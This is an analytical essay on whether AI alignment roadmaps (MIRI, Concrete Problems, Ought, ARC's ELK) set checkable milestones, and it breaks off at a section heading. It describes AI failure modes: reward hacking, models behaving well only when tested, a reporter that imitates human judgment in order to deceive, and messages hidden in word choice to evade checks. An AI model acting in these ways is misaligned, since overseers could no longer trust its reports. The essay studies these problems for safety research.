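# Do Published AI Alignment Roadmaps Contain Checkable Intermediate Milestones?

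## What makes a research milestone checkable

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Since 2014, AI companies, nonprofits and public funders have published documents explaining how they expect to make progress on it. These documents may be called agendas, plans or strategies, and all of them count as roadmaps here. Roadmaps usually concern AI more capable than anything their authors can yet test, so a reader who wants to know whether one is working has to look for signs that appear earlier.

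The usual name for the AI at issue is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He also gave a more detailed definition, which any one of three things would satisfy:

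- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance
- AI that could take over, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages as of 2016
- surveillance, weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself drives such a transition

Timing matters because researchers may be unable to try another plan if the first sign of a mistake comes from a transformative system already in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this worry in *AGI Ruin*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies these risks. He wrote that people will face the problem "on the first critical try" with whatever crude methods they have by then. He argued that science normally has unlimited retries and as much time as it needs, and that alignment researchers will have neither, though he did not call the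 problem impossible. Intermediate milestones can partly substitute for retries, since a team that misses one can still change course. Researchers disagree about how much milestones help, because some think tests on weak systems provide little evidence about strong ones.

A milestone gets its meaning from a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a piece of research is supposed to make advanced AI safer. Suppose researchers build a tool that reads a model's internal workings, the tool finds hidden goals, developers run it on every new model, and they hold back any model that fails. The plan can fail at any of these steps. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommends drawing such chains explicitly. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021) describes a "logic model", a diagram that runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes.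 It also describes an "evaluability assessment", a check beforehand on whether the programme can be reliably evaluated. The evaluability assessment is the one that matters here, though few people would think to run it on a research agenda.

### Five questions for every plan

Five questions serve as that check:

1. What would somebody observe?
2. What result counts as a pass, and what counts as a fail?
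3. By what date, or before what event?
4. Who judges, and from what evidence?
5. What changes if the team misses the milestone?

A goal is a checkable milestone if it has good answers to the first four questions. The answer to the fifth determines whether anyone has a reason to care about the result.

If a company promised "major progress on detecting hidden goals in AI models", nobody could check whether it had succeeded, because the promise doesn't specify a result anyone could observe. The company could instead commit to a test in which an outside laboratory trains forty models, plants an unwanted goal in twenty of them, and hands over all forty without labels. The company would then run its tool and report which models it flags. The test also needs a pass mark that covers both detections and false alarms. For example, to pass, the tool might have to flag at least sixteen of the twenty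 models with planted goals and no more than two of the twenty clean ones. Without the limit on false alarms, a useless tool that flagged all forty models would pass.

If a milestone is passed by finding no sign of a problem, the result is informative only if the test has already caught known flaws. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, the US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Drawing on this episode, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) advises analysts to ask, before writing "there is no evidence that" something is so, whether evidence would realistically be visible if it were so. A government hiding its preparations would leave little evidence, as would a model whose behavior conceals a flaw.

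A milestone can be tied to a calendar date or to an event. A date is easy to read, but AI may advance faster than expected, so that a milestone set for 2028 arrives after the systems it was supposed to inform. An event keeps pace with the technology, provided people can recognise it when it happens. "Transformative AI" is hard to recognise. Karnofsky's short definition depends on AI's effects, which become clear only afterwards, and he called his longer one "far from precise". Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. An event the company controls works better, such as the general release of its next model or the first time it lets a model run experiments without human approval.

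GAO lists independence among the marks of a good evaluation, meaning that people with a stake in the result have no undue control over how the evaluation is done or used. A company can grade its own milestone honestly, but an outsider who sees only the company's summary cannot tell whether the grading was honest or generous. Publishing the test set and raw results afterwards partly fixes this, even without an outside examiner.

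The last question is what the result would change. The final step of Heuer's method for intelligence analysts, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is to name in advance the observations that would significantly change the analyst's view. Heuer argued that people who have written down what would change their minds find it harder to explain those observations away when they occur. In the hidden-goals example, the company might commit to dropping the tool from its release decisions if it fails, until it passes a new test.

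None of this is exotic by the standards of research funding. The US defence research agency DARPA assesses every proposed programme with eight questions that George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, proposers must explain:

- what they are trying to do, without jargon
- how people do it today
- what is new in the approach
- who cares
- what the risks are
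- what it will cost
- how long it will take
- what the "mid-term and final 'exams'" will be

Heilmeier's question about exams covers the first two of the five questions, and his question about duration covers most of the third. He did not ask who grades the exams or what happens if a project fails them. He may not have needed to, since DARPA can reject a proposal. A company that writes a roadmap for its own research has no reviewer with that power unless it appoints one, so the two missing questions matter more for alignment plans than they did for DARPA proposals.

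### Output, process and outcome goals

A perfectly checkable goal can still be uninformative about alignment. GAO's *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2011) separates measures of a programme's activities (process), the products and services it delivers (outputs), and the results of those products and services (outcomes). These categories apply to alignment research with little change.

An output goal is a promise to produce something, such as "We will publish a report on deceptive behaviour in our models by December." A process goal is a promise to carry out a procedure, such as "We will audit every new model for hidden goals before release." An outcome goal is a promise to show that a model or method has a specific property, such as "Our audit will find at least 80% of the hidden goals that an outside team plants, with false alarms on no more than 10% of clean models."

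A reader can check whether the report was published by looking for it, and whether the audits took place with a little cooperation from the company. Neither check shows whether the audits work, because the company could publish on time and audit every model using a method that misses most hidden goals. Outcome milestones are harder to write because somebody has to build the test and defend the threshold. They are also the only kind of the three that a team can miss while working diligently, which makes them uncomfortable but also worth having.

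Output and process goals are still useful because they can reveal problems early. A team that cannot publish a report or run its own audits is unlikely to achieve anything harder. GAO says ongoing performance measurement can serve as an "early warning system" for managers, and that seems a fair description of these goals.

An outcome goal can also mislead if the model would have passed anyway. Suppose a company trains a model with an honesty method, and the model scores 95% on an honesty test. If the same model would have scored 94% without the method, the 95% score is almost no evidence that the method helped. Programme evaluators address this with impact evaluation, which compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. Alignment laboratories can often make this comparison by training a second model without the method.

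### Deadlines, pledges and thresholds

Three other kinds of commitment look like milestones, and roadmaps contain plenty of them.

A final deadline, such as "we will solve alignment by 2032", sets a date for solving the whole problem but gives a reader in 2029 no way to check whether the work is on track. By the time the company misses the deadline, the systems it needed to align may already exist. A deadline becomes useful when the plan also states what should be true halfway there.

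A resource pledge commits a company to providing money, staff or computing power. Such pledges can matter a great deal, and outsiders can sometimes verify them. But they are inputs in GAO's logic model, at the opposite end of the chain from outcomes, so a company can keep its pledge even if its researchers are pursuing a wrong idea.

Capability thresholds are the easiest to confuse with milestones, because they come with tests and consequences. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company says stronger safeguards must be in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks that describe tests and protective measures for increasingly capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Crossing a threshold shows what a model can do, but it is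 not evidence that alignment research has succeeded or failed. A framework contains an alignment milestone only if it also states a property that the safeguards or the model must be shown to have.

### How much a pass is worth

A milestone can satisfy all five questions and still provide very little evidence about whether the approach works, because some tests are easy to pass either way. Heuer used the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause it.

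Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the version that fits a test with two possible explanations. Write W for "the approach works". The probability of W after a pass is then

P(W | pass) = P(W) × P(pass | W) ÷ [P(W) × P(pass | W) + P(not W) × P(pass | not W)]

Suppose an approach has a 30% prior chance of working, and the team would pass a soft milestone 90% of the time if the approach works and 80% of the time if it does not. After a pass, the probability that the approach works is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%, so an observer should hardly change their mind. If the milestone were sharper, so that the team would still pass 90% of the time if the approach works but only 20% of the time if it does not, a pass would raise the probability to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%.

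| Milestone | Pass rate if the approach works | Pass rate if it does not | Chance it works after a pass | Chance it works after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Sharp | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| Long shot | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

*All rows start from a 30% prior chance that the approach works.*

The diagnostic value of a milestone is the probability of a pass if the approach works, divided by the probability of a pass if it does not. This ratio is 90 to 80, or 1.125, for the soft milestone and 4.5 for the sharp one. Multiplying the prior odds (3 to 7) by the ratio gives the new odds, and each further pass multiplies them again. It takes thirteen soft passes in a row to match a single sharp one if the tests are independent, and thirteen variations on one test would be much weaker evidence.

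Failing a milestone has its own ratio, separate from the ratio for passing it. The long-shot milestone in the table is a breakthrough that even a sound approach would seldom deliver on time, so failing it lowers the estimate only from 30% to 26%, though passing it would be excellent news. If a milestone is meant to give warning, a working approach must nearly always pass it. Otherwise the team can correctly say that missing it proves little.

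At a 30% prior, the team can expect to pass the soft milestone 83% of the time and the sharp one 41% of the time. A company that wants good news to report therefore has an incentive to choose the soft milestone, even if everyone involved is honest.

The percentages in such a calculation are judgments, and people will disagree about them. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in research on the method, describes this objection in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much without numbers, but the disagreement is harder to see. In alignment research, experiments can sometimes supply a rough figure. For example, if models trained without a technique pass the test for it 80% of the time, the test is probably too easy.

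"Probably" is needed because an approach can fail in more than one way. Zlotnick described an analyst weighing reports of troops moving towards a small country's border. Earlier events have already ruled out a calm neighbour, so the only alternative to invasion is a neighbour applying extreme pressure as a bluff. A bluffing neighbour would move troops too, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reports barely shift the odds of invasion. Similarly, a method that doesn't work might leave a model visibly misbehaving, or it might teach the model to behave well only when it detects a test. An examination that reliably catches visible misbehaviour can be almost useless for detecting the concealed kind.

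Zlotnick also warned that evidence becomes outdated when the hypothesis changes over time. His example was the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even if sincere, that assurance could not bind later decisions. A passing result on one generation of models becomes outdated in much the same way, so a team that relies on it should state in its plan when it will repeat the test.

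### One missed milestone and many

A sharp fail cuts the estimate from 30% to 5%. Research teams still rarely give up after one bad result, and philosophers of science have partly explained why they may be right to continue.

Karl Popper held that people can find support for almost any theory, so support should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that might well have turned out false. The soft milestone has the same problem, because it is easy to find evidence that it was met. A single real counterexample logically refutes a universal law, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper accepted that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough, since the measurement or the observer may be at fault. He compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and may later overturn. Somebody has to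 decide that the test came out as reported, which is one more reason to name the judge beforehand.

Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, moved the question from single theories to research programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a programme as a hard core of ideas that its members will not give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For decades, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory and looked for an unseen body that might be disturbing the planet. Lakatos thought they had been right to persist, even though Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

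An alignment programme might have as its hard core the idea that people can supervise a very capable AI with help from weaker AI. The belt would include the training recipe, the choice of helper model and the tasks used in the experiment. When the team misses a milestone, it can reasonably blame the recipe and try another. Lakatos asked whether the repaired theory predicts something new that its rivals do not, and whether at least some of those predictions come true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and one that predicts nothing new, or whose new predictions keep failing, is degenerating. His stock example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose defenders, he said, explained every failed forecast after the event.

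Readers can judge the health of a research programme by comparing successive versions of its roadmap. In a healthy programme, a team that misses a goal explains why and sets a new goal that it could miss if the explanation is wrong. A team in an unhealthy programme removes the missed goal from the plan, or offers explanations that never lead to a new test.

Lakatos set no limit on how long a research programme may struggle, and he allowed that a degenerating one can recover. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published. People who write alignment roadmaps expect to have far less time. A team can partly compensate by stating in advance how many missed milestones, over what period, would lead it to abandon its core idea as well as its latest method.

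## Agendas that listed open problems, 2014 to 2020

The first alignment agendas listed problems, gave arguments for why they mattered and sometimes suggested experiments. They set no dates and seldom defined what would count as success. A few years later, readers mostly had to rely on the researchers' own judgment of whether the work was going well.

### MIRI's fourteen technical problems

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the nonprofit's agenda along with six supporting papers, one for each main area of research. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, began from three challenges. They wanted to know how to build an agent (an AI system that acts to achieve goals) that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while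 its programmers correct their mistakes. From these they drew fourteen "technical problems", all of them questions, and one philosophical problem. Four of the fourteen give the flavour:

- Corrigibility: what kind of reasoning would lead an agent to treat itself as incomplete and possibly flawed, so that people can still correct it?
- Vingean reflection: how can an agent reason reliably about agents smarter than itself, when it cannot work out in advance everything they would do?
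- Ambiguity identification: given examples of good and bad outcomes, how can a system find the respects in which the examples give it no guidance?
- Logical priors: what probabilities should a reasoner with limited computing power start from when it does not know whether a mathematical statement is true?

Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing alone could never justify trusting a system smarter than its designers. They cited a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A far more capable system might find stranger shortcuts, perhaps only after deployment. Designers would therefore need to understand why the system should behave well, starting with an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve.

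Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could build the full tree, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate with practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description of general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system.

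As milestones, the fourteen problems fail the second of the five questions because they don't specify what counts as a pass. Soares and Fallenstein asked for a "satisfactory" set of priors, and asked whether anyone could formalise a certain kind of hypothetical reasoning "in a satisfactory way". They acknowledged that part of the difficulty with priors was that nobody yet knew which properties were desirable or even possible.

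### Logical induction, a precise answer to one problem

Two years later, MIRI researchers gave an unusually exact answer to the question about mathematical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory handles badly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners who have not done the calculation need a sensible probability in the meantime, such as 10%.

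Garrabrant and colleagues treated the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and traders can buy or sell shares at the reasoner's price. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of collecting $1, without knowing what the statement means. If the reasoner keeps making mistakes of this kind, the trader's profits grow without limit.

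A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited gains against its prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Each day, the trader's holdings are valued, minus what they cost, under every assignment of true and false to statements that is logically consistent with what a theorem-proving program has established by that day. The trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk, or "exploits" the market, if these net values, taken over all days and assignments, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

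Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion by constructing one. Their algorithm lists every efficient trader, gives each a budget, and merges them into a single combined trader in which later entries count for less. Each day it then finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because every trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, but these prices prevent that.

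They also published something close to a scorecard. Since it was unclear "what would count as a satisfactory solution", they collected seventeen properties that people had proposed for good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty:

- The algorithm has the first twelve. They designed it to have only two of these, and the other ten followed.
- It lacks three: eventual certainty about a general law after seeing every example of it, efficiency, and the ability to decide which questions are worth thinking about. The first of these is mathematically incompatible with properties the algorithm does have.
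- The last two they called "interesting but unclear".

The scorecard appeared in the same paper as the result, so it was not a target announced beforehand. It is still more trustworthy than a list invented to fit the result, because many of the properties come from work by philosophers and statisticians in the 1950s and 1960s, and because it includes properties the result fails to satisfy.

The theorem would be true even if formal theories of reasoning never helped anyone align an AI, so its diagnostic value as evidence for MIRI's whole approach was not far above 1. The theorem did support a narrower claim in the agenda, that people could make progress on these problems immediately.

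The rest of the theory of change had yet to be carried out. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They hoped scientists would find it easier to build reliable systems if they could relate practical approximations to an ideal algorithm with known good behaviour. Neither the agenda nor the 2016 paper set a milestone for that step. One might have been a usable method derived from logical induction, with a guarantee that existing methods lacked.

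In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion judged the work by its influence instead. The employee called the agent foundations research a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became foundational to how AI researchers discuss agency. Influence matters, but it doesn't show that the ideas are correct.

### Private research and a public verdict

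In 2017 MIRI started further projects, which *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) described only in outline. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that people could understand and align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers. The measure of progress was "deconfusion", which Soares explained as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but a student can now discuss coherently.

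MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default. Soares said that insights about alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and that explaining half-formed ideas took time from improving them. He expected substantial drawbacks, including that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

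Soares wrote that MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". Such feats sound like intermediate milestones, but he did not list them. The nearest thing to a public forecast was his remark that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

The project lasted about two more years as a main focus. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointment at the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because the work seemed to be moving too slowly, given how far off they thought advanced AI was and how hard they thought alignment would be.

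As far as the public record shows, MIRI did not base this verdict on a criterion it had announced beforehand. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave the reason as "less concrete progress than we expected", but MIRI had not published what it expected. The leadership may have seen the project miss a series of private targets or may have gradually lost confidence in it, and an outsider cannot tell which. Soares was unsure whether the problem was how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Separate milestones for each step might have helped narrow down the cause.

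MIRI also made numerical predictions about hiring and spending. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) gave six to eight as the most likely number of new research hires by the end of 2019, and the organisation had made eight by that December. It projected spending of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020, then reported that it would slightly exceed that range and explained why. Research is much harder to forecast than payroll, but MIRI could have set milestones while keeping its research secret by giving its list of feats to a trusted outsider to report each year how many it had achieved.

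MIRI did better on the fifth question, what changes after a failure, than its lack of milestones would suggest. It admitted the failure plainly and acted on it. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to see whether they could rescue the original ideas.

### Problems that came with experiments

Other researchers wanted problems they could study on the machine learning systems of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, names five problems and proposes experiments for each. It concentrates on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

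| Problem | How the cleaning robot might go wrong | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase to finish faster | Have an agent move a block past obstacles that change every time, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes | Build simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perceptions, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
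| Scalable oversight | It learns from cheap signs of success, because people rarely have time for a full inspection | Show the reward on a random 10% of attempts and compare the speed of learning |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a varied set of toy worlds with dangers that a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and check whether it knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

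These experiments are much closer to checkable milestones than MIRI's questions, because anyone with the equipment could run them and see what happened. Most lack only a numerical pass mark. In the oversight experiment, for example, the agent should learn "nearly as quickly" as one that sees every reward, and a limit of, say, 20% more attempts would have made that checkable.

Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, where they thought success "should be quite likely", so passing this first version would not have meant much. They treated it as an easy milestone, to be followed by Atari games and then by tasks with much more complex rewards, preferably in the real world. They planned a similar progression for side effects, from toy worlds to real environments and finally to "totally new applications". Even without dates, these steps let a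 reader see how far the work has progressed.

Researchers did take some of the easier steps. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of simple simulated environments. In one task, an agent has to get from one place to another without making irreversible changes to its surroundings. According to the same review, inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as an incomplete description of what the designer wants, avoids side effects "to some degree". This is partial progress, but without a pass mark nobody can say whether it was more or less than Amodei and colleagues had hoped for after five years.

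In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) based a research direction on an idea that also appears in *Concrete Problems*. Users often cannot write down what they want because they understand it only implicitly. A system can instead learn a reward function from interaction with the user, and reinforcement learning can then train an agent to score well on it. Leike and colleagues described the difficulties they expected in complex and general tasks, possible remedies, and ways to establish trust in the resulting agents. A list of expected difficulties is a useful start on a set of milestones, because each difficulty could be given a threshold beyond which the method counts as broken, but they did not set these thresholds.

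### Ought's test of factored cognition

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, set out to test an assumption that several alignment proposals share. In amplification, one such proposal, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that each handle a piece of it. In debate, another, AI systems argue and a person judges. Both depend to some extent on what Ought called factored cognition, the idea that a group can complete a complex mental task even if each member sees very little of it. If people cannot work this way, the proposals may not work however good the AI becomes.

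Ought created short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was plausible. Owain Evans, who announced the results online, stressed that the participants were people and that the experiments involved no machine learning.

Ought (2020) reported that baseline judgments, made at depth 0, were no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones. Judgments of arguments one or two levels deep did better across a range of settings. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish "some" valid arguments from invalid ones. It called the analysis exploratory, acknowledged limitations in its methods, and released the full data, including the participants' explanations.

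This was a proper test with a built-in comparison, and outsiders could check the grading. But beating chance is a weak standard. Participants might well do so on two-level arguments about film reviews even if the approach would fail on a long technical argument, where one subtle error can be hard to find among hundreds of sound steps. The result should therefore raise confidence in factored cognition a little. Ought's stated goal was to learn about the "viability" of these approaches, but that word alone doesn't specify which result would have counted against them.

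Ought later moved from human participants to language models. It released a software library and tutorial for factored cognition with these models, and developed Elicit, an AI research assistant. A reader later commented on Evans's announcement to ask what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes of this type. No stopping rule had been stated beforehand, so the change of direction could mean that the idea had failed, that language models had become a better way to test it, or that Ought had found something more useful to do.

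### Why the agendas had no dates

The five questions give a similar pattern of gaps across all this work.

| Work | What would somebody observe? | Pass mark | Date or event | Judge | What changes after a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations problems | A formal theory | "Satisfactory" | None | Not named | Not stated |
| Logical induction | A proof | Exact, but published with the result | None | Any mathematician | Not stated |
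| MIRI's private research | Unpublished "feats" | Unpublished | None | MIRI's leaders | Not stated, though MIRI did change course |
| *Concrete Problems* experiments | An agent's behaviour in a test | Mostly without numbers | None | Anyone who repeats the test | Not stated |
| Reward modelling | Expected difficulties as tasks grow harder | None | None | Not named | Not stated |
| Factored cognition | Judgments of true and false claims | None, but a baseline for comparison | None | Ought, with public data | Not stated |

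Soares and Fallenstein expected their research to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred, so their choice of problems did not depend on a forecast. They also thought that most of the work on real systems could hardly begin until someone had a design for one. In 2018 Soares added that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that researchers were still confused about how to name this one. If the main task is to find out what success would look like, researchers cannot set a pass mark until they have done that work.

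Amodei and colleagues thought that discussion of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise, and they wanted to show other machine learning researchers problems that were "ready for experimentation today". On side effects and reward hacking, where little earlier work existed, they described their aim as exploratory and their suggestions as preliminary.

These are good reasons for leaving out dates, since most dated breakthroughs in a young field would have been long-shot milestones, but they are weaker reasons for leaving out everything else. An experimental agenda can set a numerical target without a date, and any research group can say in advance how long it will pursue an idea before moving on. MIRI's leaders made that kind of judgment in 2020 when they decided progress had been too slow, but they had never told anyone what rate of progress they would consider acceptable.

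## ARC's counterexample test and the dispute over early evidence, 2021 to 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, shared MIRI's worry that a method might work on today's systems but fail on much stronger ones. In response, ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a problem, proposed ways to train a model that would solve it, and tried to invent a situation in which each proposal would fail. This test needs no AI system, so a proposal can fail it years before anyone builds the system it is for.

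### The vault and the reporter

The problem concerns an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery because the owners cannot. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage the camera would show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video this second model scores highly.

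That search might find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, leaving the video looking perfect. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though it never appears on screen. "Eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, means getting the model to report such facts. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool them all, and Christiano and colleagues disliked the idea of an arms race between owners and their own security system.

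They suggested adding a reporter, a part that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train it is to ask only about situations simple enough that people are sure of the answers, then hope it stays honest about harder ones. Two very different reporters would score perfectly in that training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human concepts. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "out of the country".
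- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, which covers all the training data. Their answers differ when the vault's AI finds a trick that people would miss, and the human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the data make even occasional mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

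### Builder against breaker

ARC treats the search for a better training method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and what bad reporter the training could produce. The builder may argue that this scenario is inconsistent. If the scenario holds up, the builder needs a new method.

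The breaker doesn't have to show that the scenario is likely. It is enough that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information to know better. Christiano and colleagues played several rounds:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on questions people can answer confidently | The reporter simulates a human observer |
| Have one person plan a trick that would fool an observer, and let the planner label the result | The reporter simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of |
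| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding of the world | Ordinary training may find some knowledge far more cheaply than anything resembling science, so the assistants cannot keep up on a similar computing budget |
| Search directly for the world model that would let people predict best | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" |

ARC called the last counterexample ontology mismatch and made it the focus of its research. It then considered ways to make training select the direct translator even when both reporters score equally well, such as favouring faster or simpler reporters, and found counterexamples to those too.

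The game has an unusually clear criterion for failure compared with the agendas of the previous decade, but its standard for passing is vaguer. A method passes when nobody can think of a counterexample "despite trying hard", which depends on who tries and for how long. The researchers themselves judge the results. They had no formal definition of what a model "knows", though they argued that this had not mattered so far because the existing proposals failed so clearly.

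One counterexample in the game refutes the claim that a method works in every case. It is much weaker evidence that the method would fail on the systems people will actually build, since the breaker may choose a very unusual world. Many useful methods would lose the game. ARC accepted this drawback because it wanted methods that would keep working "no matter how far we scale up our models".

ARC was also optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by learning what made the problem so difficult. Christiano gave roughly a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture. These forecasts are more informative than anything MIRI published about its private research, but nobody can score them cleanly because ARC didn't define "significant" or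 "major", and either kind of progress would satisfy the 2022 forecast.

### The prize contest

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play builder. It offered $5,000 for any training strategy that handled all the counterexamples published so far. A strategy could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it and it was either especially promising or took a new idea to break.

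ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already thought of.

Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help another AI with some task, on the theory that honest answers carry the most useful information. One counterexample was that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring consistency. ARC replied that the reporter could still send messages through details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

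Another proposal was to train the reporter with a penalty for sudden jumps in its answers. In the example, a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two of the camera's frames. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would also jump with that predictor.

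As a milestone, the contest had a pass mark, a deadline and a named judge, though ARC admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. It had low diagnostic value by design, because a proposal could win by forcing ARC to think of one more counterexample. By the time ARC announced the results, all the main families of proposals, including the winners, had known counterexamples.

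*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) made the underlying difficulty precise, using diagrams of cause and effect to separate what developers can observe from what is hidden from them. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. Developers never observe sunshine, so they cannot directly reward correct answers about it. The paper proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The training might instead produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true.

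The theorem rules out certainty that behavioural training will work, but such training might still usually work. It does not rule out strategies that look inside the model, which ARC had turned to.

### From honest answers to rare failures

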